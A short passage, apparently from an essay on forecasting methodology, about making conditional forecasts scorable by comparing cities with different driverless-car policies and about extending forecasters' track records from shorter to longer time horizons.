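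*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) lists conditional questions among the open problems for AI forecasters, along with how quickly their accuracy declines on unfamiliar kinds of question. One partial remedy is to choose conditions that are certain to hold in some places and not in others. Nobody can score a forecast of what happens if every country bans driverless cars, but cities make different decisions, so a forecaster can predict what will happen in those that allow the cars and in those that don't. Another partial remedy is to derive shorter-term forecasts from the same argument. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on events six to 24 months away, but leaves open how to extend track records to longer periods. The next large group of questions from the 2022 tournament comes due in 2030, when researchers can check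 whether the people who forecast best over three years also forecast best over eight.
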